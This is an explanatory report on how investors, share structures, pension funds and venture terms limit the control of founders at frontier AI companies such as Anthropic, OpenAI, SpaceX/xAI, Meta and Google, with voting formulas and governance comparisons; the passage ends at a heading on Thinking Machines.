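# How far investors, public funding and institutions limit the founders who build frontier AI

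## What founder autonomy means and who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do that work, and founders still run many of them: Dario Amodei at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Sam Altman at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Elon Musk at SpaceX, which bought the AI lab xAI in February 2026; Mark Zuckerberg at Meta; and Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China.

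These founders need other people's resources, above all money. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026, and had promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $69.8 billion of that is due within twelve months. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. Customers, lenders or shareholders will have to supply the rest. Chip makers, cloud companies, governments and researchers have other things founders need. All these groups often want the same thing as the founder, but when they disagree, someone has to give way.

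Founder autonomy is the range of decisions a founder can make and stick to when others with a stake object. Years without conflict are poor evidence of how much autonomy a founder has, because a chief executive who does what every investor already wants looks as free as one who defies them. Outsiders can also hardly tell when a founder drops a plan before proposing it because the backers would refuse.

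### Five decisions

Founders and backers repeatedly dispute five decisions: whether founders keep their jobs, how to raise and spend money, whether to release a model, whether to slow or stop development, and which customers to serve.

A founder who loses the job also loses control of the other four decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014 and went on running it for twelve years. In August 2026 Google abolished DeepMind's chief executive post. Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running and now reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts*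 (2026). Hassabis spoke of advising on strategy and giving more time to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the restructuring to late models and a string of departures. The two accounts are compatible, and when a founder leaves a post it is seldom clear who wanted the change.

Decisions about raising and spending money cover how much a company takes, from whom, and what it spends the money on. In September 2026 Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) had to come first, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. In November, according to Libero's *OpenAI, Altman*, he added that some things are easier to manage in a private company when crucial safety decisions lie ahead. So a founder may choose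 one source of money over another partly because it leaves them more freedom.

Releasing a model means deciding whether it goes out, when, and to whom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 2026 memo that the company would sometimes build for those who can pay for a new capability before bringing it to everyone, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that potentially hundreds of earlier choices lead up to a release, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it filed as minor. Outsiders who get a say only at the release may therefore find that the company has already made most of the decision.

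Slowing or stopping development is a bigger decision than holding back one model, because rivals keep developing theirs in the meantime. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis called the direction right but left the details open.

Choosing customers means deciding whom a company serves and on what conditions, and a rejected customer may retaliate. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026).

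### Formal control and leverage

Formal control is the legal power to make decisions through share votes, board seats or a charter. Leverage is the power to change a decision by withholding something the company needs, such as money, chips, permission or staff. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Formal control also need not match ownership. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But a single special share gives them just over half the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust elects most of the directors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Altman took no shares in OpenAI, so his position there rests on something other than votes. He now regrets taking none, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion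 Mistake?*, while Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026.

Alphabet is a large example of investors having leverage without formal control. In October 2026 the company lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day, after investors balked at its plan to put $205 billion into AI that year, according to Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*. These investors could not have voted the plan down, since Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes, but they could sell their shares. In an interview at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu still called leading the frontier the company's top priority. On that evidence, the sell-off cost Alphabet's owners money but did not change the plan, although a low share price matters more to a company that later needs to issue shares or borrow.

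Rosenbacke and colleagues use "control" in a stricter sense than the legal one, to mean the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still alter the outcome. A shareholder who votes once a year has formal control but lacks this stricter kind over nearly everything a laboratory does between meetings. Rosenbacke and colleagues also observe that different parties now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop.

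### When one organisation depends on another

Leverage needs an explanation, because plenty of people supply a company with things and most of them have no say in how it is run. The usual starting point is resource dependence theory, which two organisation scholars set out in a book: Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, argued that outsiders who control what an organisation needs can constrain what it does. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a set of lecture notes, lists the three conditions that make one organisation depend on another:

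1. The resource is important. This has two parts: how large a share of the organisation's inputs it makes up, and whether the organisation could keep going without it. Carmakers and computer makers both buy steel, but steel is a much larger part of a carmaker's business. A resource can also be a tiny share of costs and still be critical.
2. The holder has discretion over it. Every organisation needs electricity, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so being indispensable gives the electric company little power.
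3. There are few alternatives.

High dependence takes all three together.

Suppose a young AI company rents all its chips from one cloud company. The chips are important because training stops without them. The cloud company has discretion if it may cancel at a month's notice, and the young company has no alternatives if nobody else has chips to spare. The cloud company can then ask for things unrelated to chips, such as a board seat or first access to the next model. A change in any of these conditions would weaken its position. A five-year contract for a fixed quantity would remove most of its discretion, though the young company would have to pay even if its revenue didn't arrive. A second supplier would provide an alternative, and a way to train good models on fewer chips would make the chips less important.

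Much of this comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 treated power as the other side of dependence. The power of B over A equals the dependence of A on B:

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A depends more on B the more A cares about goals that B can help or block, and less the more easily A can reach those goals without B. B's dependence on A works the same way, so each side can have power over the other at the same time, and the difference between the two matters in a dispute. If the young company is the cloud company's largest customer, the cloud company's threat to cancel is much weaker than it looks from the contract.

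Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that people who control a company's critical resources use that power to influence who gets its top jobs. A founder's hold on the job therefore matters beyond the founder, since replacing the chief executive is one way to change all the other decisions without arguing over each. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) sets out several ways a company can respond to pressure. It can comply, but this risks further demands because others will take it as a sign that pressure works. It can hide what it is doing or dispute whether it has met the demand. It can also find other sources of the resources it needs, or try to gain power over the people pressing it.

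A founder usually has several backers, who may want different things. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, call this the most distinctive insight of resource dependence theory and say that scholars have mostly neglected it. When backers' demands conflict, a company cannot fully meet them all. A founder with many backers who disagree may therefore have more freedom than a founder with only one, although satisfying one backer can rule out things the company could have done for another.

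The theory's record is decent but uneven. Wry and colleagues examined every study in 29 leading journals that cited the 1978 book up to 2011, and found that the great majority cited it without using its ideas. Studies that tested hypotheses derived from it, about mergers, joint ventures, shared directors and changes of chief executive, largely supported them. Nienhüser also judges the theory well confirmed, but notes that Pfeffer and Salancik describe how an organisation may respond to pressure without saying systematically when it will comply and when it will resist. Their three conditions therefore help identify who has leverage over an organisation, but not who will prevail in a dispute.

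### The companies

The main builders fall into three groups by who runs them.

| Company | Who runs it | Who leads it | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Founders | Dario Amodei, co-founder | Share sales, large stakes held by Amazon and Google, customers |
| OpenAI | Founders | Sam Altman, co-founder | Private investors, subscriptions, advertising |
| SpaceX, with xAI | Founders | Elon Musk, founder | Share sales, SpaceX's other businesses |
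| Meta | Founders | Mark Zuckerberg, co-founder | Cash from its existing business |
| DeepSeek | Founders | Liang Wenfeng, founder | The founder's hedge fund, then Chinese companies and billionaires |
| Google | Hired managers, with founders in control | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet | Cash from its existing business |
| Microsoft | Hired managers | Satya Nadella, chief executive | Cash from its existing business |

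The last column matters as much as the others. In November 2025, Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* distinguished Google, Meta and Microsoft, which could pay for AI out of very large cash flows, from OpenAI, which might have to borrow. A company that pays for AI out of its own sales doesn't need to ask anyone for money. The difference has since become less clear, because Alphabet, Google's parent, is now burning cash after years of generating it, according to Acento.

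The other companies have raised very large sums from investors. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought in $81.3 billion from the public, and The Tech Portal puts the total at $107.3 billion including a private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion with the extra shares its banks could sell. OpenAI remains private and expects to list in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below its internal goal.

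Liang Wenfeng, by contrast, founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of a hedge fund's research unit and took large outside investments only in 2026. DeepSeek recently raised roughly 100 billion yuan, and Liang still owns about two-thirds of the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the new shareholders.

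Some people don't fit neatly into one group. Brin came out of early retirement and now works daily with Google's AI researchers, so he does more than control the company from a distance. At Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman is a founder in a hired manager's job. He co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Nadella recruited him in March 2024.

### Four rival claims about who decides

People who watch these companies disagree about who has the final say, and they fall roughly into four camps.

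Some argue that founders control frontier AI companies. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI's mission would come before its share price and that if the price drops, "then it falls", as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. The argument is that founders can turn away investors who attach conditions because, as Altman says, investors have wanted to buy more of these companies than was available. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) describes a similar case in China, where Liang led DeepSeek's funding round himself and emerged with firmer control of the company.

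Others hold that financiers and suppliers have the most power. Axios argued that star founders would struggle even with billions from investors, because the smartest approach fails without billions, perhaps trillions, of dollars in infrastructure. It added that the giants could end up buying startups that are short of resources. Pfeffer and Salancik made the general case long before large language models existed, writing that circumstances constrain what organisations do and that "the individual's effect is relatively small". On this view, a founder's boldness mostly reflects easy funding and will last as long as that funding continues.

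People who think states hold the real power see the present arrangement as temporary. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He expected the US government to step in for national security reasons, with some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Votes and contracts matter little in this account because a government can change the laws that make them binding.

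The remaining claim is that competition is the main constraint on all the parties above. Rosenbacke and colleagues state this most directly, arguing that a company can slow its own development but not its rivals'. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. They say the same of countries, and note Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. They argue that investment adds to the pressure, because investors have already priced in speed. If they are right, it should make little difference whether a founder, a trust or a hired manager runs a laboratory, because each would face the same rivals and reach much the same decision about pace.

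## Share votes: how founders keep control with small stakes

Shareholders of a listed company vote on a short list of matters: who sits on the board, mergers, changes to the charter, and proposals from other shareholders. They don't vote on which model to train or when to release it. The chief executive makes those decisions, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. A founder who controls the votes mainly gains the power to choose the directors, who could otherwise dismiss the founder, and this gives the founder freedom over the other decisions.

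### The voting formula

With one vote per share, a founder who sells 80% of a company keeps 20% of the votes. Supervoting shares break the link between owning and voting. Suppose a founder owns a fraction e of all the shares, and each of those shares has k votes while everyone else's have one. The founder then has ke votes for every 1 − e votes that the others have, so the founder's part of the total is

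V = ke / (ke + 1 − e)

If a founder's shares have k votes each and all other shares have one, the founder has a majority of the votes when ke > 1 − e, or e > 1/(k + 1), where e is the founder's fraction of the equity. With ten votes per share, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. Morningstar's *SpaceX Misses the Spot for Governance-Focused Investors* gives the same figure. At ten votes per share, a founder with 20% of the equity has 71% of the votes. Going from one vote per share to ten lowers the threshold from 50% to 9.1%, but going from ten to twenty lowers it only to 4.8%.

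In practice founders also own some ordinary shares, and colleagues and early backers own some supervoting ones. If supervoting shares make up a fraction b of the company, and the founder owns a fraction s of the company in supervoting shares and a fraction a in ordinary ones, then

V = (ks + a) / (1 + (k − 1)b)

### SpaceX: a class of shares that only Musk controls

SpaceX went public in June 2026 with two classes of shares. Musk and a few insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while everyone else has only Class A shares, which carry one. Based on the share counts in SpaceX's June 3 prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk's Class B shares are 39.9% of all shares and his Class A shares are 6.5%. Class B shares as a whole are 43.6%. Musk therefore has 82.4% of the votes, (10 × 39.9 + 6.5) / (10 × 43.6 + 56.4), which matches the figure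 on the prospectus's cover.

Musk holds about 46% of the shares, though this includes 1.3 billion that will become fully his only if the company meets performance and other conditions. He can vote those 1.3 billion shares in the meantime, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes.

The separate rights of Class B holders protect Musk even more than the ten votes each share carries. Voting as a class, they elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists, and only a majority of Class B can remove Musk as director, chairman or chief executive. Other people hold roughly 477 million Class B shares, so Musk needs only slightly more than that, less than 4% of the company, to keep a majority of the class. Class B shares turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them, and the company can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Morningstar calculated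 that Musk could sell 51% of his stake and keep control, but based on the share counts he could sell much more. He would keep half of all votes with a stake of about 12%, and the board majority with a much smaller one.

SpaceX's directors do not have the formal authority to remove Musk as chief executive. Boards in dual-class companies typically keep that authority, as the Deccan Chronicle points out, even if the founder can then use shareholder votes to replace the directors. Private startups can give founders similar control by weighting votes on the board, as Thinking Machines, the lab Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, reportedly did.

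Musk has used his position to move money between his companies. SpaceX, then still private, paid for xAI with its own shares. Pension officials complained that no independent committee had examined the deal, according to LatestLY's *SpaceX IPO Governance Concerns*. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now also guarantees the payments on three leases, worth about $20.2 billion in total, that xAI's subsidiaries signed for computing equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Fortune (2026) calculated that more than three-quarters of the money from SpaceX's stock market listing would go to buying radio spectrum and repaying debts to Valor, X Corp and xAI's investors, leaving less than $18 billion for AI infrastructure. Outside shareholders might have supported these decisions, but their approval was not needed.

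### Meta and Google: the older cases

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, also have Class B shares with ten votes each, which founders and directors own. Morningstar counts Class B as 13% of Meta's shares and 7% of Alphabet's. For Meta, the formula gives Class B 1.3/(1.3 + 0.87), or about 60%, of the votes, and Zuckerberg alone holds nearly all the Class B shares.

Alphabet achieves about the same result with a different share structure. Around 45% of its shares are Class C, which have no votes. Class B shares, with ten votes each, make up 7% of the total, and Class A shares, with one vote each, make up roughly 48%. Class B therefore has 0.7/(0.7 + 0.48), or about 59%, of the votes. Alphabet can also use Class C shares to pay staff and buy businesses without diluting anyone's votes. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so control of Google depends on the two agreeing.

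Other shareholders have tried to end these arrangements for years. Morningstar found that between 79% and 92% of independent shareholders' votes have supported proposals to end the ten-vote shares at the two companies, compared with an average of about 30% for governance proposals in general. The proposals still fail. At Meta, for example, 92% of the outside votes would be only about 37% of the total.

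### Anthropic: one share with half the votes

When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, its founders' voting power was set as a fixed percentage rather than a multiple of votes per share. Their single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if the company issues more ordinary shares, the Class F share's votes increase to keep that percentage. Anthropic said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

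Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Any four of the seven can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote, as Protos noted, even though four founders together own less than 6% of the company. To do so, Dario Amodei has to persuade three of the others. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 but isn't a member of the LLC.

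The seven founders also hold ordinary shares. After the listing, each has about 3.2% of Class A, or 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express. Together these shares carry 11.2% of the votes, and the Class F share brings the total to about 61%. The founders may cast their personal votes however they like, so the 61% is a block only when all seven agree. In an ordinary dual-class company, founders with a tenth of the equity would need about fourteen votes per share to reach 61%.

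Anthropic's design differs most from the others when founders reduce their stakes. The seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity, which would cut their combined stake from about 10% of the company to about 2%. Ten-vote shares would then give them only 17% of the votes, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1%. But a founder can lose their seat in Founder LLC by selling too many shares, quitting, or being removed for cause by the others, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

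If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' Class A votes. A deadlock would therefore leave the decision to the public investors, though the founders' own ordinary shares would make up about 22% of that vote. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, the Class F share ends after a 450-day transition. Ordinary shareholders would then gain a lot of power, but slowly. The board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as KSL reported, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect in a single year.

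Anthropic has three other classes besides A and F:

- Class N is mainly for business partners and has no ordinary votes. Amazon owns 1.92 billion of these shares, more than all seven founders' Class A shares combined, and its total stake is about 14.7% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Class N shares generally become voting shares only when the partner transfers them to an unrelated buyer, so Amazon can sell votes it can't use.
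- Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders. It carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits.
- Class T is the single share through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board.

Because of Class T, the founders can elect only a minority of the board with their 61% of the votes. They can block a merger or defeat a shareholder proposal, but unlike Musk, they can't use their votes to guarantee their jobs.

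| Company | Special shares | Votes | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX | Ten-vote Class B, 44% of shares, which also elects 51% of directors | Musk 82% | Musk |
| Meta | Ten-vote Class B, 13% of shares | Class B about 60% | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet | Ten-vote Class B, 7% of shares, plus non-voting Class C | Class B about 59% | Page and Brin |
| Anthropic | One Class F share, fixed at 50.1% | Founders about 61% with ordinary shares | Four of seven founders |

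### What the pension funds did about SpaceX

On May 13, 2026, before SpaceX had published its prospectus, three officials whose pension systems oversee more than $1 trillion wrote to Musk about press reports of the company's governance rules. They were New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine, and Marcie Frost, who runs CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. They said SpaceX might have the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. public markets" at its scale, Finance News Network reported. They asked for one vote per share, a board with an independent majority, a chairman other than the chief executive, and an end to mandatory arbitration.

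SpaceX published its registration statement a week later with every provision they had attacked, according to Fortune (2026). On June 9 the Council of Institutional Investors, whose member funds hold about $5.2 trillion, tried again in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It asked for a single class of shares or, failing that, a sunset clause that would end the extra votes within seven years of the listing unless each class of shareholders chose to extend them. The June 3 prospectus had no such clause, and the listing went ahead that month.

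Some of the rules are a little milder than the complaints about them suggested, and others are just as strict:

- **Suits on the company's behalf.** In a derivative suit, shareholders sue directors for harm to the company. SpaceX, which moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, requires the people suing to hold 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. The pension officials thought that probably only Musk could meet this. Valor's funds can too, with about 3.8%, but their founder is one of the directors they would be suing. Shareholders may also combine their holdings, although that takes a very large group.
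- **Proposals.** A shareholder needs either 3% of the voting shares or $1 million worth, held for six months. The Council mentioned only the 3% test. Many investors can find $1 million, but the proposer must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Everyone except Musk has less than 18% between them, so a proposer has to canvass Musk.
- **Arbitration.** Disputes go first to the Texas Business Court, and to private arbitration only if a court finally refuses to send them there. The fallback could still matter a great deal, because only federal courts hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the main US law against securities fraud. Shareholders also give up jury trials, and they can't sue as a group unless the company agrees. An investor who lost $5,000 is unlikely to sue alone.

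The Council also objected that SpaceX let insiders sell large blocks of shares after two or three months instead of the usual six. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over a false statement in a prospectus only if they can trace their shares to that prospectus. Early investors' shares were not sold under it, and once they start trading, nobody can tell them apart from the shares that were.

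The Danish pension fund AkademikerPension refused to buy SpaceX shares, condemning the price and a "catastrophic governance structure". Unlike a fund that picks its own investments, a passive fund generally can't refuse, which is why the New York and California officials warned that SpaceX would become an "unavoidable holding".

The companies that run the indexes sped this up. Nasdaq cut the waiting period for new companies from three months to 15 days, according to the Miami Herald, and FTSE Russell and CRSP also created a fast track for very large listings. Indexes normally weight a company by its free float, the shares that the public can trade. SpaceX sold only about 4% of its shares, so its weight would have been small, but Nasdaq multiplied the float by three. Funds that track Nasdaq's indexes therefore had to buy about three times as much as under the usual method, from a small supply,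 which pushes up the price. S&P Dow Jones Indices kept its old entry rules, so funds that track the S&P 500 did not have to buy as quickly.

A founder who lists under these index rules has buyers who can't bargain over the terms. In June 2026 the pension funds needed to match the index more than the founder needed their money. The index companies do have a reasonable argument for the rules. Morningstar, which runs indexes itself, says an index should reflect what investors can buy, not judgements about governance or price.

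### Whether shareholders without votes still matter

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder can still sell. Selling takes no money from the company, because another investor buys the shares. It hurts the founder only by lowering the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and reduces the value of employees' stock.

Meta's experience in 2022 is mixed evidence on whether voting control protects founders from investor pressure. Its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year, while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. In October, the investment firm Altimeter Capital, which owned Meta shares, published a letter asking for fewer staff and less spending. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts two weeks later and went on to lower its spending plans. Zuckerberg changed course even though he could have outvoted all the other shareholders combined,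 but he kept the virtual reality project.

A fall in Meta's share price did not stop Zuckerberg's spending on AI. In October 2025 Meta told investors that it would spend $70–72 billion on capital projects that year, and that the increase in 2026 would be notably larger. The shares fell about 11% the next day. In January 2026 Meta set that year's budget at $115–135 billion, and this time the shares rose because advertising sales were growing fast. Similarly, the much larger loss in October 2026 did not change Alphabet's plans. A founder with a majority of the votes seems to change course only after a long slump that also affects staff. Anthropic's and SpaceX's founders should be more sensitive to the share price than Zuckerberg, since they may have to sell more shares.

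Lawsuits are the other route for limiting a founder's control. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. Shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, and Meta had resisted them. Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal, but they could not protect the company from legal claims. About 87% of Meta's shares are outside Class B, so the holders of those shares bore most of the cost, including those who had asked for change. We can't know whether a successful proposal would have prevented the harm, because shareholder proposals usually ask for a report or a policy and rarely bind the board.

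### Whether dual-class companies do worse

Investors who oppose dual-class shares say the structure costs money in the long run. Caroline Escott of Railpen, a British pension manager, says companies whose extra votes have no time limit generally underperform. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) partly supports her. It found that the value of American dual-class companies rose with insiders' share of the profits and fell with their share of the votes, which suggests that the gap between the two lowers a company's value. That gap is about 36 percentage points for Musk and about 47 for Meta's Class B.

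A company's age seems to matter as well. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class ones when they listed, but that this advantage faded over the following years. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely) also found that mature dual-class companies became less efficient than their single-class counterparts. These results are the main argument for a sunset on founders' extra votes. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk argued similarly about SpaceX, saying that investors may be right that Musk is the best person to lead it now, but that he will not be the best forever.

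However, the index company MSCI reported in 2018 that companies with unequal votes had beaten the market between 2007 and 2017, and that leaving them out would have cut its indexes' returns by about 0.3 percentage points a year. *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, by the law professors Goshen and Hamdani, explains why this could happen. A founder may see value in a plan that outsiders can't judge, and control lets the founder finish it even if they lose patience.

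Neither side can easily separate the effect of unequal votes from the effect of the founders. Investors accept unequal votes mostly from founders whose companies they badly want to own, so dual-class companies were unusual to begin with. The decade MSCI studied was also very good for large technology companies, several of which are dual-class. The findings on age look more solid because they come from following companies over time. They count against SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, more than against Anthropic, which is five years old.

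All these studies measure what shareholders earn. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of the Class A shares. Its founders could hold back a profitable model, as they did when they limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the share price might fall. A study of returns would count that as a failure of governance, although the founders told investors they wanted the votes to make such decisions.

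## Fundraising rounds: what founders give up to investors

Investors in a private company negotiate their terms with the founder, whereas buyers of a listed company's shares can only accept the terms offered or not buy. A founder who needs money therefore bargains over control each time the company raises more.

### How a private round works

The founder and a lead investor first agree on what the company is worth before the new money arrives, which investors call the pre-money valuation. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. If V is the pre-money valuation and I is the investment, the new investors own

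d = I / (V + I)

By June 2025 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's lab, had raised nearly $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The investors therefore got about 17% of the company ($2 billion of $12 billion).

The company creates new shares for the investors. Existing shareholders keep the shares they had, but those shares are now a smaller part of the total. This is dilution. Each round multiplies a founder's stake by 1 − d, so a founder who starts with a fraction f₀ has, after several rounds,

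f = f₀ × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃) × …

Suppose a founder owns all 10 million shares of a new company. An investor values it at $8 million and puts in $2 million. Each share costs $0.80, so the company issues 2.5 million new ones, and the founder now has 10 million out of 12.5 million, or 80%. Three more rounds might go like this:

| Round | Value before | Money raised | Part sold | Founder's stake | Stake's value on paper |
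| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $8 million | $2 million | 20% | 80% | $8 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $10 million | 20% | 64% | $32 million |
| 3 | $150 million | $50 million | 25% | 48% | $96 million |
| 4 | $800 million | $200 million | 20% | 38.4% | $384 million |

The founder gets much richer but, with one vote per share, loses the majority of votes in the third round. A lower valuation would leave the founder with even less control. If the fourth investor had valued the company at $200 million before investing, the same $200 million would have bought half of it and left the founder with 24%. Real founders usually end up with less than this because co-founders and employees also get shares.

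Investors in private companies mostly buy convertible preferred stock. When someone buys the company, these investors can either take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage. If a buyer paid $500 million for the company in the table, the fourth investor's 20% would be worth only $100 million, so that investor would take back the $200 million they invested and leave $300 million for everyone else. Converting would pay more only if the price were above $1 billion. A stronger version, participating preferred stock, would give the investor both the $200 million and 20% of the remaining $300 million, for a total of $260 million.

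Investors also ask for board seats and vetoes. A veto lets them block specific actions, such as selling the company or issuing more shares. But *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) points out that investors can't use a veto to initiate an action. They need a majority on the board to replace a chief executive or put the company up for sale.

Investors can also pay in stages. Some promise a total and release the later parts only if the company meets agreed targets. Others give the company enough for a year or two, so that the founder has to come back for more. Either way, the investors keep discretion over later funding, which resource dependence theory treats as a condition of power. Their leverage comes mostly from the next payment, since the company already has the earlier money.

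### What usually happens to founders

The best evidence on venture capital contracts comes from the 1980s and 1990s. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. On average, investors had claims on about half of the company's value and founders on about 30%. Investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of the deals and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and outside directors whom the two sides had to choose together had the deciding votes.

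Many of the contracts tied the balance of power to the company's performance. Investors had a majority of shareholder votes in 53% of the deals if the founders met all their targets, and in 69% if they missed them. In one deal, investors would take voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure. In about 15% of the deals, investors held back part of the money, and in two of those they paid only 5% at the start. In 79% of the deals, investors could demand that the company buy them out, typically after five years.

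Investors gave power back if a company did very well. In 95% of the deals, their preferred shares would convert into ordinary shares when the company listed, usually only if the listing price reached a set minimum. The median minimum was three times what the investors had paid. A founder could therefore hope to regain control by going public.

Founders who take venture money rarely still control their company after it goes public, and Zuckerberg and Musk are extreme exceptions. Broughman and Fried (2018), in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, collected more than 18,000 startups that got their first venture money between 1990 and 2012, and examined a random sample of those that listed. At the listing, a founder was still chief executive in 41% of the sampled companies. Only about 7% had a founder who ran the company and also held, with any co-founders, at least 30% of the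 votes. Three years later those figures were 21% and 2.5%. Most startups never list, so a founder taking venture money for the first time had about a 0.4% chance of having both the top job and that share of the votes at listing and keeping them for three years.

Founders lose control of the board gradually. Ewens and Malenko tracked 7,780 startups from 2002 to 2017 and found that founders and other executives controlled 47% of boards at the first financing, while investors controlled 62% by the fourth. Between these stages, companies usually had a period when independent directors held the tie-breaking vote. These directors were more common when the first investors included a firm known for replacing chief executives, which suggests that both sides wanted someone to settle disputes.

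However, founders' terms have improved. Investors controlled the board after the second financing in 60% of the startups first funded in 2003, but only about 25% of those first funded in 2013. Ewens and Malenko attribute this partly to the growing supply of capital. They also tested whether founders keep more control when they need less money, using the arrival of Amazon's cloud service in 2006, which let startups in some industries rent computers instead of buying them. Investor control fell in those industries compared with others.

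Frontier AI should reverse that second effect, because training is so expensive. In November 2025 Axios put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, heading towards $1 billion. Yet several AI founders have kept control of their boards despite needing so much money, which suggests that competition among investors has so far outweighed that need.

Investors may pay more for companies whose founders give up control. Wasserman's *The throne vs. the kingdom* examined 6,130 American startups and found that those whose founders still controlled the board, the chief executive's job or both were worth less. Wasserman explains this by saying that founders attract the money and people they need by giving up control. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of five board seats, and they promptly replaced him as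 chief executive. According to strategy+business' *For Startups, Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, the company later sold for $375 million, which Cirne admits is more than he could have got. But the cause could also run the other way, if investors push hardest for control of the companies that already look most valuable. The leading AI labs certainly don't follow the average pattern.

### Thinking Machines: one director who outvotes the rest

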